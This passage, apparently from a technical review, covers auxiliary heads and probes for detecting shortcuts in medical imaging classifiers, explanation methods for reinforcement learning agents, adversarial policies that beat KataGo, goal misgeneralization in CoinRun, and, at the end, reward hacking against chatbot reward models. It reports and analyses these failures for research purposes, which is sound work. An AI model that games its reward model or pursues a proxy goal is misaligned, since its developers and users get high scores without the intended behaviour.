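The detectors often disagreed. Linear probes flagged sex in six of the seven encoders and race in none. A clustering method flagged both attributes in all seven, and two statistical methods flagged neither. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the encoders store sex in a simple, linear form and race in a more scattered one, so an audit that used only linear probes could miss that a model encodes race.

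Kim and colleagues' results make that explanation doubtful. Their linear probes predicted race from all six frozen encoders, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.90, and one of those encoders belonged to the same DINOv2 family as one in the toolkit study. Kim and colleagues also had far more images than the toolkit study, and they reported a score, whereas the toolkit gives only a yes or no. The toolkit's probes may have missed race because of the small sample or the cut-off.

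Three of the 13 detectors cast votes that carried no information, because they raised an alarm every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Without them, three to five of the remaining ten detectors flagged sex, compared with six to eight of the original 13. A fourth detector, which looks for patterns of frequency, also raised constant false alarms when the artificial representations had 512 numbers, and at least some of the real representations were longer than that.

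Requiring detectors to agree reduces false alarms. On the artificial data, no case without a shortcut reached seven of 12 votes, and every case with a moderate or strong one did. But the detectors measure different things. Some look for an attribute in the representation, and others compare prediction accuracy between groups. Adding up their votes therefore does not show that a model uses an attribute it encodes, and Cajas and colleagues say that a detection does not establish that a model relies on the attribute.

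### Looking for clues without naming them first

Shortcut testing, weight comparison and deletion all depend on the third premise, that someone has named and labelled the attribute. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, start from the classifier's behaviour instead. They train an image generator to reproduce medical images while preserving the classifier's predictions. They adjust the generator's internal settings one at a time, keep the ones that change the prediction most, and show the altered images to a panel of experts, who try to say what has changed.

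The panel recognised many known signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. It also found clues that nobody had labelled in advance. Underexposed chest X-rays were associated with a prediction of "abnormal", and eye makeup with a prediction of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

This method gives more direct evidence of what the classifier responds to than a probe does, because it alters the input and measures the effect on the main output. But its results are hard to interpret, because one setting may change several things in an image and the experts can name only what they recognise. Lang and colleagues present the results as hypotheses and say the method was not designed to establish causes. The classifier may respond to the makeup because it suggests that the patient is a woman, and anaemia is more common in women. Researchers would need labels for both makeup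 and sex to check this.

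## How training on extra targets changes the model

Training an extra head alongside the main one changes the encoder, whereas a probe leaves the network unchanged. When the extra target is a suspected shortcut, such as a chest drain, the extra head makes the encoder represent it more clearly, which may make it easier for the main head to use. But developers can also use the drain labels to train the encoder to discard that information, as Brown and colleagues did with age.

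### Using an extra label to remove a shortcut

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, train against a known shortcut without adding a head for it. Their method needs a shortcut label, V, for every training image, but not for the images the network sees later. It starts by giving each training image a weight that makes the shortcut unrelated to the main label, Y:

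u(y, v) = P(Y = y) × P(V = v) / P(Y = y, V = v)

In the invented set of 1,000 chest X-rays, half the patients had a collapsed lung, half had a drain, and 450 had both. Each of those 450 images gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.56. Each of the 50 images showing a collapsed lung without a drain gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 5. With this weighting, each of the four combinations of disease and drain counts as 250 images, so using the drain to predict a collapsed lung is right only half the time.

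The weights make training noisier. The 100 unusual images now carry half the total weight, so the weighted set is only about as informative as 360 equally weighted images. To offset this, Makar and colleagues add a penalty:

L = Σ_i u_i × error_i + λ × MMD²

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the encoder's representations differ between images with and without the shortcut, using the same weights. It is zero only if the two sets of representations have the same distribution, so penalizing it pushes the encoder to discard information about the drain.

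Without the weights, the penalty would also make the diagnosis less accurate. In the original data, 90% of patients with a drain are sick, compared with 10% of those without. An encoder that represented the disease perfectly would produce very different representations for the two groups, so the penalty would push it to discard information about the disease. After weighting, half of each group is sick, so the penalty no longer has this effect.

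The method assumes that Y and V correlate without either causing the other. Drains violate this assumption because doctors insert them to treat the disease. The weights would still break the correlation, but a drain can reinflate the lung, so an encoder that discards everything related to drains might lose some signs of disease. The method also needs every combination of Y and V to occur in the training data. In the sets that Jabbour and colleagues built, sex matched the diagnosis perfectly, so there would be no exceptions to give more weight.

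Makar and colleagues tested the method on pneumonia in CheXpert, with sex as the shortcut. They left out many women without pneumonia to build a training set in which 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the AUC on two kinds of test set, averaged over five trials.

| Training method | Pneumonia unrelated to sex | Same correlation as in training |
|---|---|---|
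| Standard | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Penalty only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Combining the weights with the penalty worked best once the correlation was gone, but the standard network is a weak baseline. A rule that used only the patient's sex would have an AUC of about 0.86 in the last column, so a network that scored 0.71 had not learned the shortcut well. The weights alone are a fairer baseline, and adding the penalty to them raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.75.

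The team also trained networks to tell water birds from land birds in images of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. When bird and background were unrelated in the training data, every method was robust to changes in how often they matched. Developers who can collect balanced data may therefore not need the method for robustness, although the penalty still improved accuracy in that experiment.

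The version that Makar and colleagues tested handles a single two-valued shortcut, which someone has to name in advance. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) also requires a known shortcut, but changes the input at prediction time. For instance, a language model rewrites a biography so that the names and pronouns indicate a different gender while the description of the person's job stays the same.

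### Discounting a shared cause at prediction time

Makino, Geras and Cho (2022), in *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding*, leave training as it is and change how they compute an answer from the two heads' predictions. Their example is a network that detects hats and scarves in indoor photographs. The season is a confounder because it influences whether people wear either item. A network trained on these photographs may use a scarf as evidence of a hat, which could fail in another season.

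Ordinary multitask learning takes the main head's most probable answer and ignores the other head. Generative multitask learning chooses the pair of answers with the highest score:

score(y, y′) = log p(y | x) + log p(y′ | x) − α log p(y, y′)

Here x is the image, y is the main target (hat or no hat), y′ is the auxiliary target (scarf or no scarf), and p(y, y′) is the share of training images with that pair of labels. Subtracting the logarithm of p(y, y′) lowers the score of pairs that were common in training. The method gives the ordinary answer when α = 0 and assumes that all pairs are equally common in the new data when α = 1.

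Suppose 40% of the training images show a hat and a scarf, 40% show neither, and 10% show each item alone. In a new image, the head is partly hidden, and the visible part is twice as likely to look this way without a hat as with one. The neck is 16 times as likely to look this way with a scarf as without one. A network that has learned the training data well would put the chance of a scarf at 91% and the chance of a hat at 62%, because hats and scarves usually appear together.

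| Answer | Share of training images | Product of the two predictions | Product divided by share (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat and scarf | 40% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hat only | 10% | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Scarf only | 10% | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 40% | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The ordinary answer is "hat", but it changes to "no hat" once α exceeds about 0.35. If the four combinations are equally common in the new pictures, the true chance of a hat is one in three, so "no hat" is the better answer. If the new pictures resemble the training set, the chance is still 62% and the correction makes the answer worse. The best α therefore depends on data the developers have not seen, so they cannot find it by tuning on the training set.

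The formula is also an approximation because it multiplies the two predictions as if they were independent given the image, an assumption Makino and colleagues make for convenience. In the example, it favours "scarf only" over "hat and scarf" by a factor of about 2.5, but the visual evidence supports a factor of 2.

Makino and colleagues tested the method on clothing and hair in 8,035 photographs of people, and on objects and room types in a much larger set of indoor scenes. They simulated new conditions by reweighting the test images to change how often certain labels appeared together. As these frequencies moved further from the originals, the best α increased and the method improved accuracy more.

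Those main results assume that the developers know the best α. The team also tried a practical rule, which picks the largest α that keeps the accuracy loss on ordinary validation data within a set limit. With hats as the auxiliary target, this rule improved long-hair detection by roughly 20% under the most severe change. One pair of targets, long sleeves with hats as the auxiliary, did not follow the pattern. The reweighting kept the appearance of each pair fixed, as the method assumes, so these tests do not cover changes such as a new camera.

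The method also worked with two separately trained networks that shared no encoder. In that case the benefit came entirely from knowing how often the labels occurred together, since neither network had learned from the other's target.

### When other diseases become the shortcut

Extra targets can also give a network new shortcuts. Many chest X-ray models predict a dozen or more diseases at once. Very sick patients often have several of these diseases and are more likely to be lying down for the X-ray. A feature that records the patient's position would therefore help predict many diseases, and many heads would reinforce it in the shared encoder, while only one head would reinforce a feature that identifies only a hernia.

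Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, tested whether models confuse diseases in this way. RoentMod is an image generator that edits a chest X-ray to add a disease named in a text prompt. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. The main tests used six diseases, each of which had appeared in 89% to 99% of the images when requested. The team dropped emphysema and lung nodules, which the generator added less reliably.

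The researchers took X-rays with no recorded disease, added one disease to each, and measured how four existing models changed their predictions for the other five. To compare models with different scales, they converted each prediction to its percentile among that model's predictions for the whole dataset. All four models raised their predictions for diseases that the researchers had not meant to add. In ElixrB, a large general-purpose model, predictions of pneumonia and of oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another such model, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its other predictions by 20 to 58 points.

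Some of these increases were probably correct. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of images edited to show oedema, and in 35% to 50% of images edited to show the other diseases. A model that predicted an enlarged heart more strongly on those images may have been responding to a real change. This explanation works less well for hernias, which have no such link to the edits.

The experiment also doesn't show that training on several diseases caused the problem. All the models in this test predict many findings, and a network trained only on pneumonia might also react to a lung mass, because the two often occur together. Separating these explanations would require comparing networks trained on one disease with networks trained on several, using the same images and test.

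Cooke and colleagues then trained a new multitask network on real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones, most of them edited to show a disease. Adding one disease to an image now had much less effect on the network's other predictions. On NIH test images, its AUC was 0.90 for oedema and 0.75 for pneumonia, compared with 0.77 and 0.68 for an existing network trained only on real NIH images. The gains were smaller on CheXpert, which neither network had trained on, from 0.70 to 0.76 for oedema and from 0.53 to 0.55 for pneumonia. The two networks' training procedures also differed, so the edited images may not account for the whole improvement.

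Retraining also introduced an error in the opposite direction. Because the generator added one disease at a time, the new network tended to underestimate the risk of a second disease when one was already present. The researchers suggest adding several diseases to some images so that the training data includes more realistic combinations.

### Reading one head to explain another

An extra head may make a model's errors easier to understand even if it doesn't remove them. Najjar, Alshbib and Dengel (2025) tried this with satellite data in *Can Multitask Learning Enhance Model Explainability?* In their main example, a model predicts crop yields in Argentina from images. Crop type would normally be another input, but they made it an extra target.

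The network explained 82% of the variation in yield when it also predicted the crop, 77% when it received the crop as an input, and 81% when it used the satellite images alone. The extra head therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it identified the crop correctly for 99.4% of the pixels. In some soybean fields, the network made larger yield errors where it had misidentified the crop. A farmer knows what is growing in the field, so a wrong crop prediction could warn them not to trust the predicted yield.

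That warning would cover few errors, since the network rarely mistakes the crop. Errors on the main and extra tasks were also weakly linked in a second dataset, where the main task was to classify land cover and the extra heads predicted elevation, climate zone, season and weather. The correlation between errors on the main task and any extra task never exceeded 0.23, or about 5% shared variation. Najjar and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns in their error maps come from a small number of examples. Two heads can also fail on the same image because part of it is hard to read, even if neither prediction depends on the other.

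An earlier study of language models, *What's in your Head?* (Geva, Katz and colleagues, 2021), tested that dependence directly. It used a model with one head that copied answers from a passage and another that generated numbers. The copying head was trained only to answer questions whose answers appeared in the passage. On questions that required arithmetic, where the generating head gave the answer, the copying head often picked out the numbers needed. If a question asked for the combined population of three cities, for instance, those numbers would be the three separate populations.

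On 400 such questions, the copying head found 56% of the necessary numbers on average, compared with 20% for a copying head trained without the generating head. When the researchers gave the copying head more layers of its own, the figure fell to 47% or 48%, which suggests that the effect depends on how much the two heads share.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the generating head used those numbers by swapping the representations of digits in the text. They first swapped the digit that the copying head rated most likely to begin an answer with another digit, which changed the generated answer in 40.6% of cases. Swapping the two digits that the copying head rated least relevant changed the answer in 0.03% of cases, or two out of 6,051.

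This is much better support for the fourth premise than a correlation between errors, because when the researchers changed what the copying head pointed to, the main answer changed too. Still, the copying head found every necessary number for only 41% of the questions, so although its output was a useful clue to the calculation, it often left out a step.

### What happens to the worst-served group

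Extra targets can raise average accuracy without helping some people. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy in the group where a model did worst. They used the bird photographs, grouped by type of bird and background, and a small set of online comments, grouped by toxicity and the identities mentioned. The extra task was to fill in hidden parts of the image or text, which needs no additional labels.

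An invented dataset with one sound feature and one shortcut illustrates why adding reconstruction as a target might help. The shortcut was less noisy, so a network trained only on the main target tended to rely on it. But the sound feature varied more, and reconstructing a noisy input favors features that vary more. The best reconstruction gives the sound feature a weight of 0.62 and the shortcut 0.52. The danger is that a shortcut that varies more than the sound feature would get the larger weight for the same reason.

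The preference mattered only when the two features had to compete for limited capacity in the shared layer. Worst-group accuracy was then 94%, compared with 64% without the extra task. When the layer had ample capacity, the network could reconstruct both features and still use the shortcut for the main task, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore penalized the size of the shared representation in their tests on real data.

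The table shows worst-group accuracy in those tests. In the columns marked "with group labels", the researchers used the labels to choose among trained models, but not to train them.

| Training | Birds, no group labels | Birds, with group labels | Comments, no group labels | Comments, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main target only | 80.1% | 85.4% | 51.6% | 67.4% |
| Extra task | 80.1% | 85.3% | 58.3% | 68.5% |
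| Extra task and penalty | 83.3% | 87.5% | 53.7% | 69.4% |

The extra task alone helped with the comments but not with the birds. With the penalty added, it raised worst-group accuracy by 2 to 3 points over the main target alone in all four comparisons. These gains are uncertain, because results often varied by several points between random seeds. Using group labels to choose a model helped more, raising accuracy by 5 points for the birds and 16 for the comments even without an extra task. Developers who can label a modest validation set by group should probably do that first.

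The method also depended on first pretraining the network on a much larger collection of images or text. When the researchers trained the bird network from scratch without group labels, its worst-group accuracy was 4.5% with the main target alone and under 2% with the extra task and the penalty. They suggest that the dataset was too small for the network to learn the reconstruction task, so the task could not keep the network from relying on the background.

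### When to use a probe, a head or a second model

A probe is the right choice for a question about a finished model, such as whether a detector that a hospital already uses encodes the presence of a drain. Training the encoder with a new head would produce a different detector, so the answer might not apply to the original. If the probe finds the drain, the hospital should check the detector's diagnoses on images with a drain but no disease, and on images with the disease but no drain.

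Training a head makes sense when the extra prediction is useful in itself, such as crop type, or when it improves the main prediction. Developers should then repeat any earlier checks for shortcuts, because the encoder has changed. They should also check whether the new targets have become shortcuts for one another, which they can do by editing one finding at a time.

To learn whether an extra target makes a network rely more or less on a shortcut, developers need to train networks with and without that target, on the same data, and compare their main predictions. They need several networks of each kind, because the random seed alone can change the result. D'Amour and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images, which means that two networks differing only in their seed would typically be 2 or 3 points apart. Training ten of each kind would reduce the standard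 error of the average difference to about 1.1 points, so a difference of 3 points would be reasonable evidence that the extra target had an effect.

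## Extra predictions in reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns from a reward, a number it receives after each action. A game might give 10 points for collecting a coin and nothing otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state, and training changes the policy so that the agent earns more reward. An agent can earn its reward by pursuing something that merely accompanies the reward, just as a detector can get the right label from a chest drain.

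An action may pay off only much later, so many agents also estimate value, the reward still to come. The value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy is:

Q(s, a) = E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …]

Here r_t is the reward t steps later, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Different future rewards can give the same sum. With γ = 0.9, a value of 9 could mean a guaranteed 10-point coin one step away or a 90% chance of getting one now. If the game also awards points for other things, the value does not show which reward the agent is heading for.

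### Predicting signals other than reward

In 2011, Sutton and colleagues extended value to signals other than reward. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, define the resulting general value function in the same way as ordinary value, but with any measurable signal f in place of the reward:

Q_f(s, a) = E[f_0 + γ f_1 + γ² f_2 + …]

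If f is 1 whenever a robot touches a wall and 0 otherwise, Q_f is the expected number of wall contacts, with later ones counting for less. The discount γ sets the time scale. A signal that is always 1 adds up to 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

The correct prediction also depends on the policy. A forecast of wall contacts under cautious driving is little help in predicting how often a reckless driver will hit the wall, so a prediction meant to explain an agent has to be based on that agent's own policy.

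Sutton and colleagues' system, Horde, learned many such predictions in parallel. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) describes a version for robots in which each prediction has its own sensor reading, policy and time scale. Horde was meant to build up general knowledge about the world. Each prediction had its own weights, so learning one did not change any representation it shared with the others.

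### Extra tasks for faster learning

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, attached extra tasks to the encoder that the agent used to act. Their agent, UNREAL, had three:

- Pixel control divided the agent's view into a 20 × 20 grid and learned which actions would change each cell most.
- Reward prediction took three consecutive frames and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero.
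- Value replay trained the value estimate again on recent experience.

On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game, UNREAL raised the mean score from 54% of an expert human's to 87%, and the median from 45% to 92%. Jaderberg and colleagues say the mean more than doubled, but only the median did. UNREAL also matched the ordinary agent's best score in about a tenth as many steps. The benefit may have been smaller elsewhere, since *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls UNREAL's reported gain on Atari games minimal.

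On three Labyrinth levels, agents did better when their extra task was to control pixel changes than when it was to predict them. Reconstructing the whole image sped up early learning but left the final score below that of an agent with no extra task. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that reconstruction focused learning too much on irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects were rarely in view.

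They added these tasks to improve the representation, not to explain the agent, and some of their design choices would make the outputs poor explanations. For example, they trained the reward predictor on a sample in which half the cases led to a reward, although rewards in the game were rare. This is harmless if the predictor only shapes the encoder, but anyone who read its output as a forecast would expect far too many rewards. The output also would not show where the reward came from.

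### Splitting a value into its parts

If the designers know that a reward has several parts, they can have the agent predict each one separately. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits this use of reward decomposition to Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019). The reward is a sum of components, r = Σ_c r_c, and so is the value:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The Q_c values add up to the total value because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, but only if every Q_c is calculated for the same policy. Suppose an agent at a fork can reach a coin worth 10 on the left or a gem worth 10 on the right, but not both. If the coin head's estimate is based on going left and the gem head's on going right, the estimates add up to 20, which no policy can earn.

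In an invented game, the designers pay for collecting coins and also pay a bonus for reaching the wall at the end of the level. The agent compares two actions:

| | Coin | Wall | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Action B | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| A minus B | −6 | +7 | +1 |

A's total is one point higher than B's, but the totals don't show why. The parts show that the wall bonus decides the choice, since A's advantage at the wall slightly outweighs its disadvantage in coins. They also suggest reducing that bonus. If the designers halved it and the agent's later behaviour stayed the same, A would be worth 6 and B 8.5.

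With more components, a full list of differences becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore used minimal sufficient explanations, each of which gives the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the set contains only the wall, because its advantage of 7 is more than the total disadvantage of 6.

Reward decomposition, like UNREAL, began as a way to learn faster. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* gave each reward component its own head because each component was simpler to learn than the total. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) used the components as explanations for people without technical training, drawing a bar for each component of each action's value. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that an agent on a simulated highway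 learned about as well with a decomposed reward as without one.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) divides the expected reward by time step, because component bars do not show when a reward should arrive. *TalkToAgent* (2025) can divide it by time step or by component, and automates the division into components. A language model reads the code that computes the reward, identifies its parts and rewrites the code to return each one. Developers can check that the parts add up to the original reward, but this check would not catch misnamed parts.

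All these methods divide up the reward that the designers wrote. In the invented game, the wall has its own bar only because the designers rewarded reaching it. If the coin were the only source of reward, there would be a single bar, labelled "coin", even for an agent that always ran to the wall.

### Making the value depend on named predictions

General value functions remove this restriction because they can predict signals that earn no reward. But if they are only extra outputs, the agent may choose its actions without them. Lin and colleagues therefore made the agent compute its value from the predictions:

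Q(s, a) = C(Q_f1(s, a), Q_f2(s, a), …, Q_fn(s, a))

The combining function C is a small network that receives only the n named predictions. Lin and colleagues call this design an embedded self-prediction model because the predictions are about the agent's own future behaviour. If C is a weighted sum, the difference in value between two actions is the weighted sum of the differences between their predictions. For a more complicated C, the method replaces each weight with C's average slope for that prediction along the straight line from one action's predictions to the other's, and the contributions still add up exactly to the difference in value.

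This design ensures that the main output depends on what the readout measures, which is the fourth premise of the argument for extra targets. The training procedure also helps, because errors in the value adjust only C and each prediction learns only from its own signal. Training therefore cannot directly make an output named "damage" encode some other useful information.

The restriction did not reduce performance in three games. In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, two standard control problems, the restricted agents did about as well as ordinary agents. In Tug of War, a strategy game the researchers built in StarCraft 2, an agent with 17 named predictions won nearly all its games. An agent with the same 17-number bottleneck but no named targets consistently failed to learn, so the named targets also provided a useful training signal.

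The explanations revealed two weaknesses. One was in Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole without running off the track. Near the right edge, the agent pushed left, and the explanation correctly gave the cart's position as the main reason. When the researchers mirrored the state so that the cart was near the left edge, the agent still pushed left, towards the edge. The explanation showed that the pole's angle had influenced this choice more than the edge had.

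In Tug of War, the agent lost a game because it barely defended its bottom base, although it had enough resources. Its predictions showed that it could have defended the base, but it valued future damage to the enemy's top base more. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training, and they recommend more varied opponents.

In both cases the poor action was visible without the predictions, but the predictions helped explain it. The researchers chose and interpreted the examples themselves and had not yet tested whether other people could find flaws this way. The method also requires someone to name the right signals. If nobody includes the cart's position, its influence will appear in the explanation as the influence of something else.

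### KataGo's map of the board

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, has extra heads whose predictions bear directly on why it predicts a win. Players take turns placing stones, and each scores one for every point on the board that their stones occupy or surround. The final score is therefore a sum over the points on the board, plus a fixed bonus for the second player.

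In Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, KataGo's developer describes heads that predict who will own each point at the end and what the final score will be. KataGo learns by playing itself, so every finished game supplies the labels. The ownership error is:

L_own = −(1.5 / b²) Σ_l Σ_p o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

Here b is the width of the board, o(l, p) is 1 if player p ends up owning point l (0.5 if the players share it), and ô is the prediction. Two more terms train the score head. One rewards predicting the exact score, and the other penalises small errors less than large ones.

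Wu's explanation of why this helps is similar to the one for the lab results in the pneumonia networks. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, a label of "lost" does not show where the mistake was. The ownership labels produce a large error in that corner and small errors elsewhere, so the network needs fewer games to learn to judge the corner correctly.

Wu trained KataGo for about two days with and without these targets. Removing them lowered its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1,329 to 1,139. With a gap of 190 points, the stronger version would win about 75% of games between the two. Without the extra targets, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu tested six techniques by removing each in turn, and removing these targets had the largest effect.

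A network may represent territory even without such a head. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes a network that was trained only to predict human players' next moves and developed a feature that a Go player would recognise as predicted ownership.

### The circular groups

KataGo had a serious weakness despite its ownership map. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. This adversary loses to human amateurs but won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It gets KataGo to form a large group of stones in a loop, then surrounds and captures the group.

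KataGo's predicted chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the prediction was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254 and below 1% again at move 272. KataGo lost the group at move 273.

In comments on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggests that KataGo misjudges groups that form a loop because it miscounts their liberties, the empty points next to their stones. A group survives only while it has liberties. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, so it may count liberties by adding them up along a chain of stones. This works if the chain has ends, but around a loop the network may count the same liberties repeatedly, so that a group with 6 appears to have 12 or 18. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly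 right. When he edited positions to break the loop but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared.

This evidence concerns the win forecast, but the ownership head probably makes the same mistake. It uses the same encoder and learned from the same games, and a confident win forecast would be hard to reconcile with predicting the loss of a group that decides the game. The ownership map would then show the doomed loop as safely KataGo's. A Go player who compared the map with the position could see at once which group the program had misjudged, which a 99% win forecast does not show. But someone who could not judge the group for themselves would not be able to spot the error from the map.

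The ownership target did not prevent the fault, but it does not explain it either. Wu found that Leela Zero and two other programs modelled on AlphaZero also badly misjudged circular groups, although they trained without such targets. Removing the ownership head would therefore probably not have helped.

This matters to researchers who use the ownership map as a measurement. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's ownership head to estimate who controls each part of the board. To check that the results did not depend on that head, the study also had Leela Zero play 200 games to the end from a position and averaged the final ownership. This is a good check for errors peculiar to KataGo, but a weaker one for circular groups, where both programs are known to fail.

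The underlying problem was a lack of examples. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable loops arise in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so a faulty way of counting gives the right answer almost every time. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from such positions, and this share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack soon stopped working. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of these, which also used a loop but of a different shape, won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that searched 65,536 positions per move.

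Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a vision transformer, which isn't limited to passing information between neighbours, and loops fooled it too. That counts against Wu's explanation insofar as it relies on the type of network, but not insofar as it relies on scarce data.

### Running past the coin

The training data in CoinRun never distinguished two goals, a more extreme case than KataGo's games, which rarely distinguished the correct way of counting from the faulty one. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward.

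In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal.

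The number of coins collected is a poor measure of whether an agent seeks the coin, because the agent can run into it on its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. It did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

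Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates value. On 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A developer with these images could have seen that something other than the coin produced the high values.

However, the critic's estimate did not exactly match the policy's goal. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. A value estimate can therefore be misleading about what a policy does, even when it is used to train that policy.

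### Two goals with the same labels

Extra heads could not have separated the coin from the end of the level using the original training data. Suppose developers add one head to predict whether the agent will collect the coin and another to predict whether it will reach the end. In every training level, either both events happen or neither does. The two heads therefore have the same label y_i for every example x_i, and any candidate head h has the same total error on both tasks:

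Σ_i error(h(x_i), y_i^coin) = Σ_i error(h(x_i), y_i^end)

The same function is best for both heads, which differ only in the names the developers gave them. Training on more levels of the same kind or using a larger network would not change this. If the coin were then moved, the "coin" head might track either the coin or the wall, depending on which is easier to learn.

Building the value from the predictions does not help either. Suppose the value is w_coin g_coin + w_end g_end, where g_coin and g_end are the two predictions. The predictions are equal in training, so only the sum of the weights affects the value there. Weights of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) fit equally well, so an explanation could attribute all of the value to the coin, all of it to the end of the level, or half to each, and the contributions would sum to the value in every case.

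The same ambiguity can arise between two visual features. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The target in training was always both yellow and a line, so the training data didn't determine which choice was correct.

Extra heads can distinguish two goals more easily when the goals are correlated but do not coincide. In another of the team's mazes, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Because the agent picks up a key and opens a chest at different moments, separate heads for the two events would have had different labels even in training. An embedded model might then have shown that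 the keys were influencing the agent's choices, although nobody tested this.

### Moving the coin

To separate the coin from the end of the level, developers need levels in which an agent can reach one without the other. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. That is 20 moved coins in 1,000 levels. If an agent that always runs right collects 59% of them by accident, as in the replication, it misses about 8. A difference of less than 1% in total reward was apparently enough to change what the agents learned.

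Varying an object's position a little during training can keep an agent from relying on location, but not always. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level also collected coins placed anywhere in it. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

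Developers can use the same levels to test a finished agent without retraining it. They can move the coin, let the agent play, and record how often it collects the coin and how often it reaches the end. They could also train general value functions on these games to predict both events from a given state. Such predictions might be useful when running the agent is slow or dangerous, but in a game it is easier to watch where the agent goes.

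Researchers can also look for a rule inside an agent. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a small agent that sorts shapes into buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent infers the rule from feedback by trying one and switching if it fails. The study fitted a sparse autoencoder to the trained agent. This is a network that rewrites the agent's internal state as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features matched concepts in the task, and others matched particular actions under a particular rule. The researchers could identify these matches because they knew both rules and could observe the agent under each. The original CoinRun levels offered no such contrast, so a feature active near the coin would also have been active near the wall.

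## Reward models that score several attributes

Nobody has a formula for how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers can't write the reward in code as CoinRun's designers did. Instead, they train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, then train the chatbot (the policy) to earn high scores from it. The reward model is also a network trained on a single objective, and it can learn shortcuts such as scoring long answers higher. Training the chatbot on those scores can produce reward hacking, in which the score rises but the answers don't improve.

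### Fitting one score to pairs of answers

Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

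L_BT = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

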